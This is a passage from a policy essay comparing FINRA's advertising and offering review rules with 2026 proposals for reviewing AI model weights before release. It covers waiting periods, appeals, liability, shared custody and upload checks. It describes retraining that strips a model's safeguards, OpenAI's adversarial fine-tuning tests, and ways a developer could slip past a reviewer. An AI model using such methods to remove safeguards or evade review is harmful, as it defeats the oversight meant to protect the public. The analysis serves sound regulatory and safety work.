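The difference seems to come entirely from new firms. They made 1,295 of the early filings, and 69% of those were faulty. Without them, about 6% of early filings were faulty, a lower rate than for late filings. FINRA's figures therefore support early review of inexperienced firms much more strongly than early review of particular products.

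But new products can cause similar trouble. Global Relay's *FINRA report* says that about 70% of the cryptocurrency marketing FINRA reviewed from one three-month period in 2022 showed potential violations. The firms reviewed may not have been typical, and a potential violation isn't a proven one, but the rate is close to that for new firms.

Because firms can file communications after they start using them, FINRA accepts that many errors will reach the public. A 10% failure rate works out to about 17,000 faulty communications over three years that firms had already used when staff read them. A firm can take 10 business days to file, and the review took another 15 on average in 2025, so a misleading advertisement could run for five weeks before the firm heard from FINRA. In 2023, when reviews were slower, it could have run for almost ten weeks.

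### Changes to the filing rules

FINRA has been moving more of its review to after publication. In 2016 it proposed to let new firms file within 10 business days after use, because they had to wait two weeks just to update their websites. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2016) records that FINRA dropped the idea after reading the public comments.

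One of those comments came from Hugh Berkson, then president of an association of lawyers who represent investors. In *Comment Letter*, Berkson (2016) argued that a later review would not protect customers who had already lost their life savings to an unknown firm with a flashy commercial. He also thought that having to file in advance deterred dishonest firms, and doubted that FINRA's penalties could replace that deterrent, since total fines in advertising cases had fallen by 73% in 2013. His association has an interest in strict rules, but the 69% failure rate suggests it was right about new firms.

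Another change in 2016 better supports opponents of pre-clearance. Until then, firms had to file advertisements containing a bond fund's volatility rating, a measure of how much its price moves with the market, before using them, and had to include a long list of disclosures. FINRA found that firms had rarely, if ever, filed such an advertisement in the 16 years since the rule took effect, and it believed these requirements had discouraged them. The few it received had generally met the standards. With the SEC's approval, FINRA cut the disclosures and required filing after use instead of before. Staff who looked only at the filings would have seen almost no violations and missed the useful information that firms had decided not to publish.

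In July 2026 FINRA proposed further changes. Each firm would decide, under written procedures based on risk, which advertisements a principal must approve in advance. FINRA thinks the current requirement works badly for social media and for the volume of material that AI can generate. Firms would also file homemade fund rankings after using them, not before. FINRA proposed this because only 13% of the 1,315 rankings filed from 2023 to 2025 were faulty, and firms waited an average of 17 business days for a review. FINRA concedes that more investors might act on misleading information before anyone corrects it, but considers the risk low.

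The proposal is stricter for new firms. Their year of advance filing currently begins when they become members, but about 60% of those that file wait at least 91 business days before their first filing, and much of the year has passed by then. Under the proposal, the year would begin with the first filing.

These changes are not yet in force. When Connors, Leon and colleagues wrote *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210* (2026), the proposal still had to go through public comment, possible revision and SEC review. FINRA has separately proposed letting firms advertise projected returns under strict conditions, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Amends Its Proposal to Allow Projected Performance in Communications* (2026).

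### Withdrawing an advertisement

FINRA can review most advertisements after firms start using them because a firm can withdraw an advertisement. FINRA made this argument in 2016 for bond-fund ratings, saying that filing after use was enough because staff could recommend changes to a misleading advertisement or tell the firm to stop using it.

Getting a firm to correct misleading communications can take years. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Misleading Communications* describes a firm that FINRA warned in October 2020 about problematic statements to the public. The firm didn't deal with them until November 2023. It accepted a censure and a $10,000 fine, and agreed to remove the misleading content and revamp its website. That delay is a poor result for a reviewer, but new customers did eventually stop seeing the claims. If the firm had published dangerous model weights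 instead, removing them would have done little, because people could have kept copies.

FINRA can also order a firm to repay customers who lost money. As Berkson's example of lost life savings shows, repayment is imperfect, because the firm may be bankrupt by the time anyone complains. Still, most misleading advertisements do limited harm, and money can make up for most of it. An epidemic started with a model's help would do much greater harm, most of which money could not make up for.

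A second reason for late review is that FINRA receives tens of thousands of advertisements a year, many of which are out of date within months. Holding each one for 17 business days would burden firms heavily for little benefit. This reason also doesn't apply to the most dangerous weights, because frontier models are few enough to review one by one.

### Which rules would work for weights

Rule 5110 is a closer match for weights than the advertising rules. A public offering is a single large event that is hard to undo once thousands of people own the shares, and members can't begin selling until FINRA has answered. The reviewer judges only one narrow matter but can still hold up the sale. A reviewer of weights could similarly decide whether a model gives too much help with biological weapons, without vouching for anything else about it.

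FINRA's reviewers have much clearer standards than reviewers of model weights would have. For example, Rule 5110 prohibits underwriters from receiving an expense allowance of more than 3% of the offering's proceeds if they don't have to account for it. A reviewer can check that by reading the contract. No one has set a comparable limit on how much a model may help an amateur virologist, and a reviewer would have to test the model to measure how much it helps.

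FINRA's exemption for experienced issuers would be a mistake for weights. Investors can learn a good deal about a company's shares from its long record and large public market, but a developer with a spotless record may well be the first to train a model with a dangerous new ability. Giving new firms extra attention, as FINRA does, would also be a mistake, because a new developer may test its models badly but is dangerous mainly if those models are highly capable. The options rule is a better guide because it applies to every firm that advertises a risky product in a certain way.

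Using advance filing as a penalty would limit review to AI developers that had broken the rules and leave the rest free to publish. But if a developer's violation was publishing dangerous weights, the order would protect the public only from its next model. FINRA's procedure is also too slow for AI. A developer that received a notice would have 21 days to publish whatever it had ready, and could gain more time by asking for a hearing. FINRA can tolerate a few more weeks of misleading advertisements, but a reviewer of weights would need the order to take effect at once, with the hearing afterward.

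The penalty would work better for violations that come before any dangerous release. A developer that filed a safety report late or left out an unfavorable test result could lose the right to publish its less capable models without review. Nobody would have suffered irreversible harm, and the reviewer would have good reason to look more closely. But the reviewer would need to find such violations early, and would have few chances to notice a pattern if a developer publishes only two models a year.

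FINRA's exclusion for unchanged material would need much narrower limits if it applied to model weights. A new color scheme obviously doesn't alter what an advertisement claims. But a brief retraining may remove a model's safeguards while leaving most of its weights nearly the same, so the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its importance. Compressing a model that has already passed review is closer to FINRA's idea of an immaterial change.

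The restriction on how firms describe a review would carry over easily. A developer could say that its model had passed review, but could not advertise the model as safe or suggest that the reviewer had endorsed it.

A rule requiring a named manager's approval would also be easy to write for AI. Microsoft's approval requirement did not stop researchers from uploading WizardLM-2. A rule like FINRA's would make one person answerable for each upload, giving that person a strong reason to control who can upload weights. Principals at FINRA's member firms are careful partly because FINRA can bar them from working for any member firm. AI developers have no licensed managers, so a self-regulatory organization for AI would have to set up licensing before it could make a similar threat.

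## How a filing and review rule for model weights would work

FINRA makes underwriters wait for its answer before they sell shares in a public offering, but lets firms use most advertisements before anyone reviews them. People who call for a FINRA for AI could mean either arrangement. Five proposals from 2026 differ on whether a reviewer could stop a release, and they leave most steps of a review unsettled.

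### The proposals of 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July a standards body that the industry would fund and the US government would oversee. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that developers would at first submit their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, every model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

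In the voluntary stage, the body couldn't block any release. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who accepts the practical case for starting this way but wants a precise timetable for making the reviews mandatory. Voluntary review is especially weak for open weights, because a developer that expects to fail can publish without a review.

Google had proposed a similar body, which it called a FARO, in June. Thomas complains that Google's plan and the others for a supervised SRO contain little about enforcement. All the plans hold models to a standard before deployment, but they have no common approach to who would check or what would happen to a developer that disputed or ignored a decision.

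Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another plan. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg story based on anonymous sources, an independent regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set the standards. It was unclear which tests the regulator would run or who would pay for it.

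Thomas (2026) proposes the most detailed plan in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Membership in a self-regulatory organization (SRO) would be compulsory, and a model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only its developer would use it. For example, if a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit further tests. If the results were poor, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the company.

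Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would have a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration review releases. Axios reports that the agency he proposes could block releases from its first day.

| Proposal | Who would review | When | Power to block | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis's standards body | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Up to 30 days before release | None at first, then a compulsory test for the US market | Three companies plan a version without federal oversight |
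| Google's FARO | Industry body modeled on FINRA | Before deployment | Models would have to meet a standard, but enforcement is unclear | Google has joined the three-company plan |
| Treasury plan | Regulator reporting to the SEC | Unclear | Unclear | Under White House review in July, with no public decision since |
| Thomas's SRO | Industry body under a federal agency | Before deployment, including internal use | Yes | Congress would have to pass a law |
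| Amodei's agency | Federal agency | Before release | Yes, from the first day | No such agency exists, but bills in Congress contain similar powers |

The government's effort had stalled by September. 李 relays a report, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The three companies hoped to open their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Stan. It would support outside testing and certify auditors, but its planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself.

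Some members of Congress want much stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which Congress has passed. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government testers inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the act would take 18 months to take effect. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

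Six companies have promised to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor can criticize a decision to publish, but that doesn't give the auditor the power to stop it.

### What it could mean to reverse a release

The FAA can ground aircraft already in service, so an agency modeled on it might be expected to reverse releases as well as block them. To reverse the release of a closed model, it would order the developer to switch the model off. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order such shutdowns and require leading companies to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Nobody can build such a switch for ordinary weights on other people's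 computers. If the bill covered open weights, a developer could comply only by not publishing them.

Amodei's agency could order an American developer to take down its download page, and perhaps order American websites to remove their copies. Thomas's SRO could suspend a member's model, but for open weights this would affect only companies still distributing or running it. Under the mandatory version of Hassabis's plan, a model that lost its approval presumably could no longer be used in products sold in the United States. Google's FARO might impose the same restriction. The Treasury plan is too vague to tell what it would allow.

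None of these orders would affect private copies, so a reviewer deciding whether to clear open weights should treat the decision as final, even if it is legally reversible.

### Who would control the reviewer

The companies that would pay for most of these bodies sell closed models and lose customers to free models of similar quality, so they would gain if the reviewer were too strict with open weights. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, but most companies able to notice a cartel would also be competitors. 李 adds that the planned authority isn't expected to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers at first. Those developers might later have to meet standards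 that others wrote.

Thomas thinks this danger is smaller than it looks, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance costs little by comparison. This is a good answer for a rival that trains its own frontier model from scratch, but a weaker one for a developer that builds on someone else's weights or uses distillation, which costs far less. It also doesn't address the standard itself. A rule against publishing any model whose safeguards users can remove would cost nothing to comply with, but it would ban nearly all open weights.

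A reviewer could also be too lenient with the companies that fund it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA has faced the same complaint. Kahn cites its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than following the rules.

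Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three on the board, and would let developers elect the industry members jointly instead of each having a seat. New independent members would need majority support from both groups. A charge on companies that provide computing power would fund the SRO, so no single developer could threaten to stop paying. The government supervisor, not the SRO, would set the rules for open-weight models. This last provision probably matters most here, since it would keep sellers of closed models from voting on the rules for their open competitors.

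Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders would pay for defining "safe". The Cato Institute would split review by subject, with one private body for biology, another for computer security, and a federal agency overseeing each. Several bodies are harder to capture than one, although developers might seek review from the most lenient one. For open weights, a finding of danger from any one body would have to be enough to delay release, because a model that is safe in biology can still be dangerous in computer security.

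### Which releases need a filing

A developer that wants to publish a new model's weights first has to know whether the rule applies. Thomas would start with models trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models on the market exceed. This threshold is easy to apply because a developer can count operations before testing the model. But it measures the scale of training, as Thomas admits, and not what the model can do. A distilled model could fall below it and still be dangerous. Thomas would let the supervisor replace the threshold with a test of ability later, and designate individual companies that arrange their affairs to avoid the rule.

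Hassabis would use benchmarks that change as models improve. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified threshold for cyber abilities, which keeps attackers from learning exactly what worries the government but makes it harder for developers to tell whether the order covers them. Combining a computing threshold with tests would probably work best. Models above the threshold, and smaller ones distilled from them, could go through a few inexpensive public tests, and only those with high scores would need a full review.

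The rule also has to treat publication as a separate event. A draft statute by Dean Ball distinguishes publishing weights from running a model for customers and from supplying it on a device, which would be a useful distinction in a filing rule. A developer might get approval to sell access to a model because it promised to monitor users and block certain requests, then decide a year later to publish the weights. If the law required only one approval per model, the developer could publish them without the reviewer ever having considered what happens when those protections are gone.

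### The exact version, and who holds it

The reviewer has to be sure it is testing the same model the developer will publish. The developer can identify each file with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. The filing would list the hashes of the weights and any compressed versions, and anyone could check the published files against that list. Users who found copies of WizardLM-2 on unofficial sites had no such list from a reviewer.

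The reviewer has to find out what retraining can do, so it needs more than chat access to the model. It should also ask for any version the developer kept from before safety training, and for a description of any dangerous material the developer removed from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues say that outside testers now see only what companies choose to show them, under confidentiality agreements that are renewed or changed with each release. A filing rule would have to require developers to give the reviewer access.

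Giving a reviewer access to unreleased weights creates a risk of leaks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with unreleased models from every leading developer would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A theft does the most harm when the reviewer blocks the model, because the thief then has the weights that the review was supposed to keep out of circulation. If the reviewer clears the model, the thief has gained only a few weeks, since everyone can soon download it.

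The reviewer could avoid holding the weights by running its tests on the developer's machines. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put testers inside companies would make this easier. But the reviewer would depend on the developer to provide the right files and enough computing power, though the hashes would help it check the files.

The results also need protection, because a report on how to retrain a model for work on pathogens is partly a set of instructions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing a general rating, giving detailed findings only to the developer, and classifying the most dangerous details. A developer whose release was blocked would need enough of those details to challenge the decision.

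### Testing the model as an attacker would change it

OpenAI ran this kind of test itself on gpt-oss before publishing the model in August 2025. In July, it had delayed the release for more safety testing. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI retrained the model under controlled conditions to perform malicious tasks, to help decide whether to release it.

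OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and computer security. For biology, it let the model browse the web and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. For computer security, it trained the model to solve practice hacking challenges in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It then ran the same tests of dangerous ability on the retrained versions and on other open and closed models.

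The retrained versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss might have made slightly more biological ability available than other open-weight models had, but OpenAI found no substantial advance and published the model.

This is a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. OpenAI's method assumed that users would remove the safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues report that users have since made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without them. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than nearly any attacker, so its failure to produce a very dangerous model was informative. But it was judging its own product by its own standards, and no outsider could have overruled it. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting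 comparable tests.

The comparison with other open models was the more relevant of the two, because o3's weights were not public. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for such a comparison shifts as new models are released. If a reviewer allowed each release to be up to 3% more capable than the last, ten releases could raise the available capability by 34% without anyone finding a substantial increase. A reviewer should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the open models available when the rule began.

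Under a filing rule, the developer could do the malicious retraining first and hand over its methods and results. The reviewer would repeat some of the tests and try methods of its own. Özcan and colleagues recommend adapting the safety case, a document in which a developer makes precise claims about safety and gives the evidence and reasoning for each. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked on safety cases. In this example, the central claim might be that retraining with up to a certain amount of computing power doesn't help an untrained person make a pathogen. The reviewer could then try to refute that claim.

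Nguyen and colleagues prefer certifying a company's testing process to certifying a model once, because AI systems keep changing. This objection to one-time certification is stronger for closed models, which developers update constantly, than for a published file, which stays the same. But the software around the file and the skill of the people retraining it do change, so the reviewer should leave a margin for improvements it can't yet test.

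### The waiting period and what silence means

Accounts of Hassabis's plan disagree about the waiting period. Axios reports it as up to 30 days, as do Nguyen and colleagues, while Kahn reports it as at least 30. A developer could meet an "up to" rule by submitting its model the day before release, while an "at least" rule would guarantee the reviewer a month.

A month may not be long enough to retrain a large model in several ways and test the results, but the cost of delay grows quickly. The hypothetical model described earlier would bring $2 billion in benefits over a year before a better one replaced it. Delaying its release by 30 days would cost about $164 million. Wrongly blocking one harmless model in twenty would cost another $100 million on average, however long the review took. At these costs, a 30-day review is worthwhile if more than about 0.7% of models are dangerous, compared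 with 1.6% for a three-month review.

The law also has to specify what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that requires CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. That capacity is uncertain, and Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

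Suppose the reviewer has two teams and each takes 30 days to test a model, so they can test about 24 a year. If developers file 36 a year, about twelve will go untested under a rule that treats the reviewer's silence as approval. Under a rule that treats silence as refusal, the queue will grow by about one model a month, and developers of harmless models will wait longer and longer.

If the reviewer doesn't respond, the law could allow or block publication depending on how dangerous the model might be. If the cheap tests show that a model is no more capable than existing open models, the developer could publish after 30 days unless the reviewer objected. If the model might be the first to reach a new level of danger, the developer would have to wait for the reviewer's answer. To prevent indefinite delays, the law could require the reviewer to explain any extension in writing and let the developer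 ask a court to set a deadline. The review period shouldn't begin until the developer has submitted all the required files.

### Conditions and appeals

The reviewer may want to approve a model on certain conditions. A developer can't monitor users or add a filter after publishing the weights, so it must be able to meet the conditions before release. For example, it could remove a virology module, retrain the model on filtered data, or give software companies time to fix the flaws the model can find.

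As one of its ideas for speeding up review, the Cato Institute suggests that a model with minor deficiencies could get a provisional certificate and a limited time to fix them. The developer of a closed model could sell it in the meantime. Open weights are a problem for this idea because the uncorrected version would stay in circulation after the developer published the correction.

If the reviewer blocks the model, Thomas would let the developer appeal to the SRO's board, then to the government supervisor and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute wants a federal agency to make the blocking decision itself, or to review it promptly before it takes effect, because billions of dollars may depend on the decision. It also suggests that Congress decide in advance whether a developer can deploy a model under temporary safeguards during an appeal. Congress would have to rule this out for open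 weights, since publishing them would make the appeal pointless. The reviewer could still let the developer sell access to the model during the appeal, which would reduce the cost of waiting, and the law could set a short deadline for each stage.

The opposite mistake, clearing a dangerous model, is harder to correct because an appeal after the upload would be useless. A few days between the decision and the release would give the supervising agency a chance to object.

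### Approval as a legal shield

A developer whose cleared model contributes to a disaster will tell the court that an expert reviewer approved it. Some plans would make that approval a formal defense. Thomas describes a California bill, SB 813, that would give legal benefits to companies whose models pass review by licensed private verifiers. He also describes a proposal that would shield developers from liability if they joined a certified private body.

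A liability shield gives developers a reason to take part in a voluntary system. Under a compulsory review they have to take part anyway, so the shield would achieve very little. It would also weaken their reason to look for dangers that the reviewer hadn't asked about. A developer with doubts about a model could keep them to itself, pass the required tests and leave any victims without a claim.

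The SAFE AI Act draft, by contrast, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A moderate rule would let a court treat the clearance as evidence, but not proof, that the developer was careful. The court would disregard the clearance if the filing had been misleading.

### Which later versions need a new filing

Developers usually publish a model more than once, as they correct faults, compress the weights and release versions for particular tasks. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the regulator 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a "substantial" modification. The draft federal bill in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* would require a new public report before or when a substantially modified model is released.

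Neither description gives a definition, and changes to weights are hard to classify by size. It would be better to ask whether the reviewer's tests already covered the change. If the reviewer used a certain amount of computing power to retrain the model maliciously and the model stayed below the danger level, the reviewer has already considered most of what ordinary retraining with less computing power could do. The developer could then publish a version retrained within that limit after sending the reviewer its hash. The developer would need to file again if the retraining used more computing power than the tests had, or added data on a dangerous subject that the tests hadn't used.

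Basing the filing rule on the reviewer's tests would also help with versions of a cleared model that other people make. Ball's draft statute treats anyone who retrains a model as the developer of the result. If a filing rule adopted that definition without a threshold, a student who adapted a cleared model to write poetry might have to file it. A rule based on the tests would let nearly everyone who adapts a cleared model publish the result without filing, but would still require a company that spent millions of dollars retraining one to file before publishing.

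### What could stop an upload

The description so far assumes that the developer obeys the reviewer. If the developer or one of its employees decides to publish anyway, the block's effectiveness depends on what prevents the weights from being uploaded. The bills in Congress propose government orders, and both governments and developers have used staged access. Shared custody, checks by download sites and a forfeitable bond could be added, but they don't appear in the five plans as Axios, Bloomberg and Thomas describe them.

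| Method | How it would work | Main weakness | Proposed or conceivable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government order or injunction | An official or judge forbids publication | The developer can disobey | Blocking orders proposed, advance injunctions conceivable |
| Shared custody | Nobody can unlock the weights alone | The developer needs usable weights to run the model | Conceivable |
| Checks by hosting sites | A site refuses weights without clearance | The developer can publish elsewhere | Conceivable for downloads |
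| Forfeitable bond | The developer loses a deposit if it publishes without clearance | Some developers can't afford it or don't care | Conceivable |
| Staged access | More people get access as tests go well | Anyone who receives the weights can leak them | Proposed and partly in use |

An injunction is a court order to do or not do something. Thomas would let the supervising agency sue to suspend a model if the SRO failed to act. An agency with similar powers might ask for an order before the upload, once it had learned of the developer's plans from a filing. The people responsible for ignoring the order could face fines or jail, which would frighten some executives more than a fine on the company. But a judge usually raises the fine each day until the offender obeys, and a developer that has already published can't obey.

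Shared custody would add a physical obstacle to publishing the weights. The developer would encrypt them, and a program would split the key among the developer, the reviewer and a third party, so that any two could unlock the file. No employee or chief executive could then publish it alone. This protection is hard to maintain because the developer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Special hardware could keep the decrypted weights inside the processors, but the developer would have to use it everywhere, including during training.

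A simpler measure is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than nine days to send, which would give someone time to notice the transfer. But a model with eight billion weights at the same precision would take under five hours. Someone other than the developer would have to control the limit, or the developer could lift it.

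Hugging Face could ask a covered developer for proof of clearance before accepting its weights, and check that the uploaded file's hash matches the cleared one. This check would have prevented an accident like the WizardLM-2 release. A list of forbidden hashes would be much less useful, because changing one weight gives the file a new hash. A determined developer could still avoid the check by publishing the weights on its own website or through a peer-to-peer network, where users download pieces of the file from one another. Thomas would place duties on companies that run models for customers, which would cover much commercial use but wouldn't stop people from downloading the weights.

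Requiring developers to deposit a bond with the reviewer would make the penalty larger and quicker to collect. In the earlier example, expulsion and the maximum fine came to $301 million, too little to deter a release worth $400 million. A $100 million bond would raise the total to $401 million, just enough if punishment were certain. The reviewer would already hold the money, so the developer couldn't delay payment for years. But if the developer could otherwise earn 10% a year on that money, the bond would cost it $10 million a year even if it never broke a rule. That would exclude many small developers unless the bond's size depended on the danger. Developers would also have to post the bond before they had a model worth publishing, since a developer that intended to break the rule wouldn't post one voluntarily.

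Staged access relies less on threats. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's announcement that, at the government's request, its closed model GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of trusted partners. The government later cleared a broad launch. A developer of open weights could start the same way, then sell access to the public, and later let customers retrain the model on the developer's machines. Outsiders would discover much of what retraining can do while the developer could still stop them.

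Özcan and colleagues suggest that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. This would help a hospital or university that needs to run a model privately, but each additional user could leak the weights. If each of 100 institutions had an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%, compared with about 10% for ten institutions.

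## Which AI rules act before a release and which act after

No rule in force in the United States, the European Union or China requires AI developers in general to get approval before they publish a model's weights. Some rules apply before a release, but the developer still decides whether to publish the weights. Most of these rules only require the developer to test the model or publish documents about it, and one invites the developer to let the government try the model first.

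### The NTIA's advice in 2024

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 but decided against it for the time being. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, had asked the NTIA to study "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could seriously threaten public safety or national security.

NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of the resulting report, compares three policies. The government could restrict publication, or monitor open models and prepare to respond if they became dangerous, or leave them alone and perhaps subsidize them. The possible restrictions include a ban, export controls, mandatory staged release, and a requirement that an agency approve a model's license before the developer publishes the weights. Approving only the license would achieve little, because criminals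 would ignore its terms.

The NTIA thought restrictions might make it harder for amateurs to design biological weapons and for rival countries to build on American models. But researchers would lose access to models they study, developers might move abroad, and the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing weights. Restrictions based on size could also miss serious harm, because people were already making sexual images of children with models well below the 10 billion weights at which a model counted as dual-use.

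In 2024, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting the release of model weights, or to rule out restrictions on later models. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and act if the risks grew. If that evidence comes from the misuse of a released model, the government can still stop the release of later dangerous models, but it is too late to stop that one.

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026). Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap has since narrowed, at least in cyber abilities, so the NTIA's case for monitoring open models is stronger than it was in 2024. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 may be some of the evidence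 the agency was waiting for.

### Early government access under Executive Order 14409

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a wider voluntary program.

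Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. Those partners then have time to fix weaknesses in important computer systems before the public gets the model.

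The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, not from public release as news reports often describe, so the government could see a model well over a month before the public does. But because the limit is "up to" 30 days, a developer also stays within it by offering the government the model only a day before giving it to partners.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he was concerned that it could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reported. According to CGTN, White House staff had believed the investor David Sacks was a supporter and were blindsided by his position. Sacks wrote that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation.

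Section 3(c) of the order gives opponents of pre-clearance an explicit assurance that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. But Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep any other powers they have. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

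The order's definition of a covered model leaves out biological capabilities. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at breaking into computers, would not be covered. That is a serious gap for open weights, because defenses against pathogens take much longer to develop than software fixes.

### The exemption for open-weight models

On August 4, officials previewed the resulting framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but the White House did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cite three unnamed people in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* who said it would not apply to open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says the framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber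 abilities. Developers and the White House might disagree about which models qualify.

None of these accounts quotes an official reason for the exemption, but Dahlkamp and colleagues describe two considerations that probably influenced it. Open models did not yet match the best American closed models, and the administration wanted to avoid rules so burdensome that the United States would lose the AI race to China.

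The first consideration is weaker than it looks, because an open model that reaches a level closed models reached six months earlier may still be the first at that level that nobody can switch off. The government will often have seen the same abilities in a closed model by then, which gives defenders a head start. But seeing what the closed model can do, either with its safeguards and its developer's monitoring or in tests without them, does not show the government how easily people could retrain the new open model for an attack.

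Although concern about competition with China is a good argument against a long compulsory review, it is a weak reason to leave open models out of a voluntary review that lasts at most 30 days, because a developer in a hurry can decline.

The exemption may not have lasted. According to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open models. Xinhua reported that open models might face review later if their abilities advanced suddenly. By August 13, the White House was reportedly preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the program (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026).

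It is hard to establish whether it did so, because the framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026). The order itself contains no exemption, since it defines a covered model by cyber ability and does not distinguish between open and closed weights. Agencies could therefore end the exemption without a new order.

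Critics have objected to the secrecy more than to the exemption. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and said that secret, voluntary rules could not govern the world's most important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Defenders of the secrecy told Mitchell that publication could harm national security and that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test itself, but saw none for hiding how the program works. This seems right, because publishing the procedure would tell an attacker very little, while a developer needs to know how to take part and what happens to its model.

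Smaller developers had more reason to complain. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, attended the preview, but most open-source developers were left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework. They argued in their letter (ARI, 2026) that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage and could entrench the largest companies' models. An exemption spares open developers a review, but if it ends, those who never saw the framework will be the least prepared for review.

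### The White House Accord

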